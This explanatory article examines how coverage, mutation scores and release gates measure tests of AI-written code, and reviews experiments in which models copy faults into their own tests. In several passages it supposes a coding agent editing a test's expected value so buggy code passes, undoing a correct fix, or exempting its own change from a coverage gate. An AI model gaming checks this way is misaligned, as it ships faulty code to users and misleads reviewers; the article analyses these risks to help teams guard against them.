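# Test coverage and test quality as conditions for deploying AI-written software

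## What tests, coverage and mutation scores measure

An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger program on a chosen input and checks the result. Teams collect these tests in a test suite and run it whenever someone proposes a change. Many teams reject the change if any test fails. Some also require the tests to run a minimum share of the code, and a few want evidence that the tests fail when the code is faulty. A release gate is a rule that automatically blocks a change until conditions like these hold.

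Teams devised these rules for code that people wrote. Coding agents, AI systems that edit a code repository, run commands and submit changes with little human intervention, now write code, tests or both. A team that cannot read everything an agent submits will be tempted to rely on the gate instead. Whether that is wise depends on what the gate's numbers measure. They are easy to compute but also to misread. Every one of them can be perfect while the program is wrong, as a four-line function can show.

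### How a change reaches users

A developer or an agent edits a private copy of the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code. (Google and Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, call this a "changelist", or CL.) A server applies the change, builds the program and runs the tests. Reviewers read the change alongside the test results. Once they approve it, someone merges it into the main branch, the copy from which the team builds its releases. A later job deploys a build to the machines that serve users.

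A gate can stop a change at the merge or at the deployment. *Managing protected branches*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, explains how repository owners can block the merge of any pull request that fails its "status checks" or lacks a set number of approving reviews. A status check is a pass-or-fail result from an automated job, so a team can turn a test run, a coverage threshold or a mutation threshold into one. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists deployment rules that wait for a person's approval, impose a delay, admit only certain branches or leave the decision to an outside system, such as a code-quality tool. A deployment job must satisfy these rules before it can start or read the passwords and keys of the system it deploys to.

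Chromium runs a coverage gate for some of its teams. Chromium's *Code Coverage in Gerrit* (Gerrit is the project's code-review tool) says the gate blocks a change if the tests run less than a preset share of its new or modified lines, 70% by default. The author can add tests and try again, or bypass the gate by writing a reason in the change description. Accepted categories include trivial changes, code that is hard to test, experimental code that is unlikely to reach users, a plan to write the tests in a separate change, and "other". Letting authors exempt their own changes may do little harm among colleagues who will ask questions later, but a team that lets an agent write its own change descriptions has to decide whether the agent may also bypass the gate this way.

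Google uses tests to gate code changes and shows coverage figures and mutation results in code review as information. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 150 million test executions a day gating 40,000 submitted changes, or several thousand per change. The author of a change may ignore a mutation result unless a human reviewer marks it as mandatory.

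### What coverage counts

*Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that a test suite is hardest to judge once it has stopped finding bugs, because the tests may be weak or the program may be mostly correct. Coverage is the usual way to tell which, since a tool can compute it even when every test passes.

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that the tests execute. A tool watches which parts of the program run while the suite is running, and then divides:

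line coverage = executable lines that at least one test runs ÷ all executable lines

branch coverage = branch outcomes that at least one test takes ÷ all branch outcomes

Line coverage excludes comments and blank lines because they are not executable. Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision in the code, so an "if" has two. According to Groce and colleagues, working programmers use almost no other coverage measures, except the stricter modified condition/decision coverage that US aviation regulators require for airborne software.

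Take a shop whose specification, the statement of what the program should do, gives 10% off orders of 100 or more. A programmer, human or otherwise, writes this function:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The specification requires a discount on totals of 100 and above, but the function discounts only totals above 100. It therefore charges 100 for an order of exactly 100, which should cost 90. The function is correct for every other total.

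A test with an order of 150 runs the comparison and the discounted return, so it covers two of the three lines in the function's body and one of the two branch outcomes. Adding a test with an order of 50 brings both line and branch coverage to 100%.

The two measures can also give different results. Suppose the programmer had set the price to the total, lowered it by 10% for totals above 100, and then returned it. If the order of 150 were the only test, it would run every line but never skip the discount, so line coverage would be 100% and branch coverage 50%. This is a reason to prefer branch coverage, though it also has gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests that language models wrote, gives the example of a guard that reads "if the object is null or empty", where null means that there is no object at all. One test with an empty text and one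 with a non-empty text cover both outcomes of the "if", so branch coverage is full even though no test supplies null.

A gate on a single change needs a narrower measure, because a large and well-tested file can hide a small untested edit:

changed-line coverage = added or modified executable lines that at least one test runs ÷ all added or modified executable lines

Changed-line coverage, the share of added or modified executable lines that tests run, is called delta coverage at Google, incremental coverage at Chromium, and often diff coverage elsewhere. Suppose tests run 180 of a file's 190 executable lines, and an agent adds 10 more, of which the tests run 4. Coverage of the file is 184 out of 200, or 92%, but changed-line coverage is 40%, and Chromium's default threshold would block the change. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic et al., 2019) describes this focus on the individual change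 as a key part of making coverage useful to developers at a company that computes it for a billion lines of code daily. However, an edit can break code it does not touch. If an agent alters what a function returns, every caller that relied on the old value may go wrong, but changed-line coverage does not count the callers' unchanged lines.

### Tests that run the code and check nothing

Suite A runs the function on the two orders, 150 and 50, but has no assertions, the statements in a test that compare an actual result with an expected one. It reaches 100% line and branch coverage, and every test passes. The tests would also pass if the function returned minus seven for every order, because only a crash would make them fail.

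Suite A is an extreme case, but milder ones look like reasonable tests. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a function that creates an empty buffer, copies some stored content into it and returns it. The test runs every line of the function but asserts only that the result is not null. Copying the content is the function's whole purpose, yet the test still passes if someone deletes the line that does it.

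In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Panta, a tool in which a language model writes tests and then repairs them, returned a fixed placeholder in 1,073 of 3,580 attempts. The placeholder asserts only that true is true, but it can compile and pass, which is all that a gate on passing tests requires. Shi and colleagues also note that a coverage tool can record the lines a test ran before one of its assertions failed. A coverage figure alone therefore doesn't show that the tests pass, so a gate has to check coverage and test results separately.

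Suite A lacks an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. The oracle is usually an assertion with an expected value. Coverage does not measure the oracle at all, and mutation analysis is the standard remedy.

### What a mutation score adds

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. A tool produces mutants by rule. Google's, for instance, swaps arithmetic operators, comparisons, and "and" with "or", inserts operators such as negation, and deletes statements. The tool then runs the existing tests against each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected, or "killed", the mutant. If all tests pass, the mutant has survived, and the team has learned of a fault that its tests would miss.

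mutation score = detected mutants ÷ all mutants

This example uses four mutants of the discount function. The first changes "above 100" to "at least 100", the second changes "above" to "below", the third removes the discount, and the fourth returns 0 where the original returns the full price. The table shows the price that each version returns.

| Order | Specification | Present code | "At least" | "Below" | No discount | Returns 0 |
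|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 150 | 150 | 135 |

Suite A detects none of the four mutants because it fails only when the code crashes, and none of them crashes. Its mutation score is 0%, although its coverage figures are 100%.

Suite B uses the same two orders and asserts that the code charges 135 for the order of 150 and 50 for the order of 50. Coverage is unchanged. The "below" mutant now fails on both orders, the no-discount mutant fails on 150, and the zero mutant fails on 50, so Suite B detects 3 of the 4 mutants. The "at least" mutant survives because it differs from the current code only at exactly 100, which Suite B doesn't test.

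A surviving mutant like this is a reason to write another test. Suppose an agent writes one by running the function on 100, getting 100 back and recording that as the expected answer. Adding this test to Suite B gives Suite C, which passes, has full line and branch coverage, and detects all 4 mutants, for a perfect mutation score. But the function still overcharges customers who spend exactly 100, and that wrong price is now the expected answer in the new test.

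In the table, the column for the "at least" mutant is identical to the column for the specification because that mutant is the correct program. Suite C's last point therefore came from rejecting a correct program.

Suite D also starts from Suite B, but its author reads the specification and asserts that 100 costs 90. That test fails on the present code and exposes the bug. A gate that requires passing tests now blocks the change, and somebody must consult the specification to determine whether the test or the code is wrong. An agent told to get the tests passing could instead change the 90 in the test to 100, which would turn Suite D into Suite C and clear every threshold.

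If the programmer repairs the function and the tool makes the same kinds of mutants from the repaired version, including one that changes "at least" to "above", Suite D detects 4 of 4. The wrong function with Suite C and the right function with Suite D then have the same figures, so no threshold on those figures can separate them.

A mutation score has a more practical difficulty too. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no test can detect them. These are equivalent mutants. If the shop prices everything in whole units, then "above 100" and "101 or more" describe the same orders, and a mutant that swaps one for the other is equivalent. (If an order can come to 100.50, it is not.) Add it to the four above, and Suite C's score falls to 4 of 5, or 80%, with no means of raising it. The stricter formula removes such mutants from the count:

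adjusted mutation score = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice a person has to check whether a mutant behaves differently from the original. Other mutants are detectable but not worth a test. Petrović and colleagues mention a mutant that changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which affects memory use but nothing that a user would see. A test for it would tie the suite to an implementation detail and raise false alarms later. Google's developers at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be "unproductive", meaning either equivalent to the original or not worth a test. Filters that the company built from their feedback cut the figure to 11%. Google does not require changes to reach a mutation score. It shows reviewers a small selection of surviving mutants in changed lines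 that the tests already cover, since mutants in uncovered lines would survive anyway. An agent might work through a long list of surviving mutants, but tests for the unproductive ones would be no more useful.

### From a fault to a failing test

Testers have a standard account of how a test exposes a fault, and it explains the results of all four suites. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) sets it out after the textbook by Ammann and Offutt, and begins with three words that ordinary speech mixes up. A fault is the defect in the code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault causes when it runs. A failure is incorrect behaviour on the outside. For a test to get from the fault to a failure that somebody notices, four things have to happen:

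1. The test reaches the faulty code.
2. The faulty code is triggered, so that the program enters a wrong state.
3. The wrong state carries through to an output.
4. The test compares that output, in the part that is wrong, with the right answer.

The technical names are reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) connects the scheme with earlier work by Voas on execution, infection and propagation. It credits Li and Offutt with adding revealability, on the ground that in automated testing a wrong output goes unnoticed unless the oracle picks it up. *FLIMs* (2025) writes the chain as a formula for a mutant *m* and a test *t*:

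detected(m, t) ⇔ reach(m, t) ∧ infect(m) ∧ propagate(m) ∧ reveal(m, t)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a single missing condition lets the fault through.

The fault in the discount function is in the comparison. Every test of the function runs the comparison, but only an order of exactly 100 makes it false when it should be true, which causes the function to return the wrong price. Suites A and B never trigger the fault. Suite C does, but its assertion expects the same wrong price, so the test passes. Suite D triggers the fault and detects it, because its assertion expects the correct price.

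Tests that reach a fault may rarely trigger it. If a tool draws whole-number orders at random from 1 to 200, each test reaches the fault and has one chance in 200 of triggering it. A hundred such tests will almost certainly achieve full branch coverage, but the probability that none triggers the fault is (199/200)^100, or about 61%.

A fault can also produce a wrong value inside a program without changing its output. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works through a program that finds the smaller of two numbers, A and B. The program stores A as its provisional answer and replaces it with B if B is smaller. A mutant stores B at the start instead. Every test runs the altered line, and the stored value is wrong whenever A and B differ. But if A is 5 and B is 3, the original replaces 5 with 3, the mutant holds 3 from the start,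 and both return 3. The outputs differ only if B is greater than A.

*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) observes that automated tests usually examine specific portions of a program's output, so an oracle misses a failure if the wrong value is in a part it doesn't examine. Google's buffer test, for example, checked that a buffer came back but did not check its contents.

In Apple's "goto fail" security bug, which Groce and colleagues discuss, a programmer had duplicated a line that jumps to the end of a function. The duplicate stood outside the condition that should have guarded it, so the program skipped the check of the server's key and could report success. No test could reach the skipped lines, so a coverage report would have marked them as never run. Groce and colleagues caution that a team might still have ignored the gap, because that case is awkward to test and hardly anyone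 requires 100% statement coverage.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program replied to a message by sending back the number of bytes given in the message's length field, without checking that the message was that long. An attacker could overstate the length and receive whatever lay next in memory, possibly passwords or private keys. A message with the correct length runs the same faulty line and gets a proper reply. Groce and colleagues think there is probably no difference in line or branch coverage between test suites that could expose Heartbleed and suites that could not. Mutation analysis did not seem to them to help either, since a suite would need a way to detect that the program had read past the end of the message.

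Coverage measures only whether the tests reach the code. A mutation score also measures whether a seeded fault produces a wrong state, whether that state affects the output, and whether an assertion catches it, provided that the tool counts "strong" kills. Under the "weak" definition, a mutant counts as killed once it produces a wrong state, even if that state affects no output, so the score doesn't measure the assertions. A team that sets a threshold should know which definition its tool uses.

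Even strong kills are judged against the original program, not the specification. *Formal Analysis* defines a test as killing a mutant if and only if the test's output on the mutant differs from its output on the original program. If the original program is wrong, tests that expect its incorrect output can still raise the score, which is how Suite C got a perfect one.

Coverage and mutation scores can also miss requirements that the programmer never implemented. Suppose the shop's specification also caps the discount at 50, but the programmer forgot the cap. No code exists for the cap, so there is nothing to cover or mutate, and both scores can still be 100%. A test based on the specification, which checks that an order of 1,000 is charged at 950, reveals the omission because the function charges 900.

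### Where the right answer comes from

A test's usefulness depends on the expected value in its assertion and on how the test's author chose that value. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They argue that tools have become good at generating inputs, but that automating oracles has received much less attention, which limits test automation overall.

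Their survey defines an oracle as a partial function from a test's inputs and observed responses to true or false, meaning that it gives no answer for some cases. The survey contrasts this with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and is unavailable except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For an order of 100, Suite B's oracle gives no answer. Suite C's oracle accepts the wrong price, 100, and rejects the correct one, 90, so it is neither sound nor complete. We can judge the oracles in this example because the discount function is trivial enough for the ground truth to be known.

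Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, dealt with specified oracles, which check a program against a formal specification. These are the best kind, but few teams have them. Specifications are often missing, and Barr and colleagues write that existing ones "rapidly fall out of date". Suite D used an informal version, in which a person read one sentence and worked out one number.

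Another 76 publications dealt with implicit oracles, which treat behaviour that is nearly always wrong in any program, such as a crash, as a failure. Suite A had only this oracle, which takes no effort to write but doesn't check whether a discount is right.

Derived oracles, the subject of 245 publications, take the expected answer from another source, often an earlier version of the program. Regression tests do this by recording present behaviour to detect later changes. As Barr and colleagues put it, they rest on the assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality. This assumption is good for a program that has run for years and whose users are content, and requiring code to pass regression tests gives real protection when an agent reorganises such a program. Shi and colleagues explicitly adopt the assumption in their study, treating the existing function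 as the reference.

An earlier version of a program cannot serve as the oracle for new behaviour. In Barr and colleagues' notation, if D is the oracle for one version and the next version adds a feature, the next oracle is D plus ΔD, where ΔD covers the addition. The old version cannot supply ΔD because it never had the feature. If an agent writes the discount function and then records its outputs as tests, as in suite C, ΔD comes from the new code, so the tests compare that code with itself.

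Some derived oracles avoid this circle by using more than one run or more than one program. A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between several runs, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of them. In the shop, doubling an order that already qualifies for the discount should double its price. The present code charges 100 for an order of 100 and 180 for an order of 200, so the check reveals the bug even if nobody has worked out that the first order should cost 90. The tester still had to know from the specification that an order of 100 qualifies. A pseudo-oracle is a second version of the program, perhaps written by a different team in a different language. Disagreements between the two versions point to faults. Its value depends on the versions being independent, because if one author writes both and misreads the rule the same way each time, both will charge 100 and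 the comparison will miss the bug.

The remaining 56 publications in the survey cover testing without an automated oracle. As a last resort, a person who knows what the program is for checks its behavior, and the research is about reducing how much that person has to check. People are slow and make mistakes, but they can know things that appear nowhere in the code.

Barr and colleagues trace back to Alan Turing the advice that the developer and the tester should be separate and communicate through assertions, which the developer writes and the tester checks. A coding agent that writes a function and then derives the tests from it fills both roles, and experiments show that models in this position do copy faulty behaviour into their tests.

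## Experiments on tests that a model writes for its own code

When a programmer misreads a rule, a separate tester will often read it correctly and write a test that the code fails. If a model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the rule the same way in both, so the tests pass and the change can pass the release gate.

### What shared mistakes do to a gate

Suppose a model writes code and tests for 1,000 tasks, and misreads the specification in 10% of the programs and 10% of the test suites. For simplicity, assume that each specification has only one possible misreading and that the tests fail whenever they disagree with the code. If the mistakes are independent, 10 of the 100 faulty programs will have tests with the same misreading. If the mistakes are correlated, more of them will, even though the error rates for code and tests are still 10% each. The table's last column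 uses 80 as an assumed number for this case.

| Out of 1,000 tasks | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Code right, tests right (suite passes) | 810 | 880 |
| Code wrong, tests right (fault caught) | 90 | 20 |
| Code right, tests wrong (false alarm) | 90 | 20 |
| Code and tests wrong in the same way (suite passes) | 10 | 80 |

With independent mistakes, 820 programs pass their tests, and 10 of them (1.2%) are faulty. With correlated mistakes, 960 pass, and 80 of them (8.3%) are faulty. Without any tests, 10% would be faulty, so the gate achieves very little when mistakes are correlated. It would also look healthier to the team, because more changes pass and there are fewer false alarms.

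The general rule is:

P(fault gets through) = P(code is wrong) × P(tests share the mistake, given that the code is wrong)

A better programmer, human or model, lowers the first probability. The second depends on how the tests were produced, and several experiments have tried to measure it.

### Tests written with and without sight of the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, give two reasons to expect correlated mistakes in code and tests written by the same model. The model is likely to bring the same assumptions to both. It also produces text piece by piece, and everything already in the conversation, including any faulty code, influences what it writes next. They call the result error propagation, meaning that a fault in the code reappears as a wrong expected value in the tests.

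Konstantinou and colleagues began by collecting faulty programs. They used three benchmarks that supply a description, a correct reference solution and a set of tests for every task. HumanEval+ has 164 Python problems, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones that draw on 139 software libraries. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and the "mini" versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) each wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers ran these against the benchmarks' tests and kept those that gave at least one wrong answer, except programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

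The models then wrote tests for these programs under different conditions. In what the paper calls the test-driven workflow, a model saw only the task description, in a fresh session. In the agentic workflow, the conversation contained a request for code, the faulty program presented as the model's own answer, and then a request for tests. Other runs used fresh sessions but supplied the faulty program, with or without the description. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not revise assertions in response to test failures.

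A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests from the test-driven workflow detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the model had seen the faulty code detected about 14%. The difference came from whether the model had seen the faulty programs. These already existed in both workflows, although the paper describes the test-driven one as testing before coding.

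The table shows how many percentage points more faults each model detected from the description alone than under each alternative, across the three benchmarks combined. All of the alternatives show the model the faulty code. Three of them each add a prompting technique: the model first summarises the code in words, reasons step by step about the expected behaviour (chain of thought), or drafts tests and then answers questions meant to reveal errors in them (chain of verification).

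| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Agentic workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

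(The paper's own averages suggest a slip or two in these figures. Its average of 13.4 points for chain of thought would fit a gap of about 21 for GPT-4.1-mini, and its average of 11.7 for the agentic workflow is a point below the mean of that column.)

Every gap is statistically significant, and the prompting techniques did not narrow it. When the models were shown the code, detection fell by an average of 13.2 points under a plain prompt, 13.4 under chain of thought and chain of verification, and 15.5 when the model summarised first. Supplying the description along with the code raised detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone, which is not significant. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code when they had it.

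Konstantinou and colleagues also tried deliberately weakened MBPP descriptions, some with vaguer wording, taken from an earlier study of code generation. Tests written from these descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. This is encouraging for teams with poor specifications. But MBPP's problems are public and simple, so a model may be able to guess what a vague description leaves out, which would be much harder with a company's private pricing rules.

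A coverage gate would have missed the difference between the workflows, because average line coverage was between 95% and 99.2% for every model in both. The number of tests doesn't explain the results either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests under chain of verification and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set detected more faults. A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently. The description-only tests did not trigger more faults, and often triggered fewer. The most likely explanation is that tests written with the code in view triggered the faults but asserted the wrong answer, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the assertions directly.

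The 25% and 14% shouldn't be taken as rates for ordinary work, because Konstantinou and colleagues selected faults that are hard to detect, which lowers both figures. The tasks are also short, and the models are mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families. The experiment leaves out running the tests and correcting the code or the test after a failure, which a real agent would do. It still supports the comparison between workflows, because each model was tested on the same faults in both, and all five did worse when given the code.

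A fresh session also removes only one source of correlation, the faulty program in the conversation. The same model still reads the same description and may misread it again. This may explain some of the 75% of faults that the test-driven workflow missed, but how many is unknown because the experiment did not include tests written by a different model or a person.

### How faulty code changes the expected answer

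Older models behaved in much the same way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave eleven models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation a task description, a program, or both, and varied whether the program was correct. When the models had a description and correct code, 73.9% of their tests were right, meaning that they passed on the correct program, compared with 47.1% when they had a description and incorrect code. Nearly all of GPT-4's wrong tests on HumanEval had a valid input and a wrong expected value, except when the model had seen only incorrect code. About half of the wrong tests then had invalid inputs too.

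Their detection rates are much higher than those of Konstantinou and colleagues, probably because they did not select difficult faults. Averaged over three benchmarks, the models detected the fault in 69% of the incorrect programs when they saw only the description, 63% when they saw both the description and the program, and 42% when they saw only the program. The order is familiar, but here the description still helped a lot after the model had seen the code. How far a written specification can offset faulty code is therefore less settled than it would seem from the newer paper alone.

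Huang and colleagues also compared the tests models wrote after reading their own code with those they wrote after reading code from elsewhere. Incorrect code from elsewhere lowered the accuracy of the tests by 17.1 points on average, and a model's own incorrect code lowered it by 8.5. Results vary widely between models, so the exact ratio may not mean much. But the finding should discourage teams from assuming that a second model solves the problem, because a model that reads the faulty program can reproduce the fault in its tests.

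There is little evidence from real projects. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks from two collections of real Python bugs but could use only 41, because in most of the rest no model wrote a correct test from either version of the code. On those 41 tasks, tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from incorrect code detected 7.1%. These figures count a test suite only if all its tests are correct. When each correct test is counted separately, the rates are 35.3% and 31.0%, a much smaller gap than the halving that the paper emphasises.

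*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, looked only at assertions. The researchers gave a model the start of a test, which sets up the input, and asked it to write the assertion. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the models tended to record what the program did instead of what it should do, although their tests had more potential to detect faults than those of EvoSuite, an older test generator that treats the code's behaviour as correct.

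A bug in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, is an example. It is number 14 for that library in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. The faulty method, StringUtils.equals, should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. It accepts different types of Java text object, including String, which can't be changed once created, and StringBuilder, which can. A String containing "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" should therefore count as equal.

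The faulty version handles missing values and identical objects correctly, then calls String's built-in comparison, which returns true only if the other object is also a String. The method therefore returns false for a String and a StringBuilder that both contain "abc". The repaired version uses the built-in comparison only when both objects are Strings, and otherwise compares the characters.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, showed the same model a faulty and a repaired version of the code, using the same prompt template. The model wrote a test asserting that two objects are equal when it was shown the repaired version, and one asserting that the same objects are not equal when it was shown the faulty version.

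The model had chosen the input that exposes the bug. Its test reaches the faulty line, triggers the fault and receives the wrong answer, but passes because its assertion specifies that answer. A gate would count the faulty line as covered. If a developer later fixed the method, the test would fail, and the developer would have to work out that the test was wrong and the fix was correct. An agent instructed to keep the suite passing might undo the fix.

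Zhao and colleagues offer this as one illustration, and it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. The model also had some evidence of the method's purpose from its name, "equals", and from its parameters, which accept any kind of text, but in this case the body of the method influenced the model more.

### When the model does not follow the code

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found that models did nearly the opposite. They took Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and kept those for which a model had written a fully passing test suite. They then changed each program's behaviour by editing about one line, for example replacing a plus with a minus. In a new session, they gave the same model only the changed program and asked for passing tests with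 high coverage. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models wrote 119,163 tests for the changed programs, and 23,977 of them failed. Haroon and colleagues ran the failing tests on the original programs, which the models had not seen in that session. All but 240 passed there and also ran the edited code, so about 99% of the failing tests checked for the behaviour from before the edit.

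One of the programs reads a number n and then n strings, and prints how many different strings it found. After the edit, it reads only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 tested the edited program with ten different strings and expected 10. The program ignored the last string and printed 9, so the test failed.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns memorized in training and overlook what the given code does. They may well be right, since these are public problems with many published solutions. But a careful human tester might write the same test, because a program that asks for ten strings and reads nine looks like it has a bug. If the edit had been an accident, the failing test would have caught it. Haroon and colleagues treat the edit as a new requirement, but they didn't tell the model that it was one.

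The experiment was also likely to produce a figure near 99%. Haroon and colleagues kept only programs that the model had already tested without error, so few of its new tests would fail for unrelated reasons. The figure covers only the tests that failed, about a fifth of the total.

The expected answer came from faulty code in the StringUtils case and from the usual version of a familiar problem in the string-counting case. A model may rely more on its own expectations when it has seen many similar programs. That would help it notice faults in common tasks but leave it more dependent on the code in unusual ones. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. A team that reads only the pass rate can't tell where an expected value came from.

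### Protection against later changes

Tests derived from code can still serve as regression tests for a program that already works. Huang and colleagues accept this use for mature code but warn that tests derived from immature code are more likely to "bake in" errors. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' data, coverage gives some indication of bug detection when the code given to the model is correct, but very little when that code is already faulty.

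Tests that an agent writes for its own new feature may be useful later, but the decision to deploy the feature comes first. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* notes that developers of test generators usually judge their tools by whether the generated tests pass and cover the changed code. A test that expects the wrong behavior from faulty code meets both criteria, so it counts as a success.

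Tests give this protection only if they are kept, and models asked for a new suite do not reproduce the old one. Haroon and colleagues made edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty "else", and asked models for new tests. On average, only 18.1% of the new tests ran the same lines as an earlier test. The average pass rate was 78.9%, although the earlier suites had all passed and the programs still did the same thing. An agent that rewrites the tests whenever it rewrites the code therefore loses most of the earlier tests that a regression suite is supposed to preserve, and adds tests that fail on working code.

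### Whether agents benefit from their own tests

Writing tests might help an agent produce better code, even if those tests are poor evidence for a gate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue and the repository, and the benchmark runs its own tests to check whether the agent's change resolves the issue.

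When given no instructions about testing, the models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. Models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran four models again on the same issues, telling two to write new test files and the other two not to.

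| Model | Instruction | Issues where test writing changed as asked | Resolved before | Resolved after | 95% interval for the change in resolution rate (points) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
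| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

(Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers usually charge.)

None of the changes in resolved issues is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the tests are useless. Both models that had to stop writing them resolved slightly fewer issues, and the intervals include a loss of around six points, which would matter to a team. Chen and colleagues also caution against that conclusion. They ran each condition only once per issue, and some of the earlier runs used a different version of the agent software. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it resolved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously resolved.

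The effect may be small because much of what looks like testing is the agent finding out what the code does. For each issue that it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 5 assertions and about 20 statements that print a value from the running program. All five models that wrote enough files to compare wrote more of these print statements than assertions. Printing values is a reasonable way to work, but it establishes little about whether the result is right. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests, which people had written, so they still had checks when told not to create new files.

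Running tests more often was not a sign of success either. Across all six models, agents that had written test files ran them 6.45 times per issue on the issues they failed to resolve and 4.82 times on those they resolved, presumably because hard issues lead to more attempts of every kind. A long record of test runs attached to an agent's change is therefore no reason for a reviewer to trust the change.

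### Stronger models

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of the experiments includes a frontier model from the second half of 2026, so the latest models may copy fewer faults into their tests.

The earlier results only modestly support that expectation. Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost the same losses in the agentic workflow, although only GPT-5-mini used its reasoning mode. These comparisons cover a narrow range of models, and the older models are now far behind current ones.

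Stronger models should at least write fewer faulty programs. If the model in the opening calculation misread 2% of specifications instead of 10%, and its tests still repeated 80% of its mistakes, 16 faulty programs in 1,000 would pass their tests instead of 80. The improvement would come entirely from better code, because the tests would still catch only one faulty program in five.

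## Studies of whether coverage and mutation scores predict bug detection

A team that sets a threshold for coverage or mutation score assumes that test suites above it find more bugs than suites below it. Researchers check this by collecting many suites, computing each one's score, counting the bugs it detects and seeing whether higher-scoring suites detect more. They first did this with human-written tests, and still disagreed about the results when models began to write tests.

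The studies report the relationship as a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of test suites in which the suite with the higher score is also more effective, minus the share in which it is less effective. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.8 means that the score ranks 90% of pairs correctly, and a τ of 0.2 means 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a common scale, correlations below 0.4 are weak, those from 0.4 to 0.7 are moderate, and those from 0.7 to 0.9 are strong.

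### Human-written tests and the size of the suite

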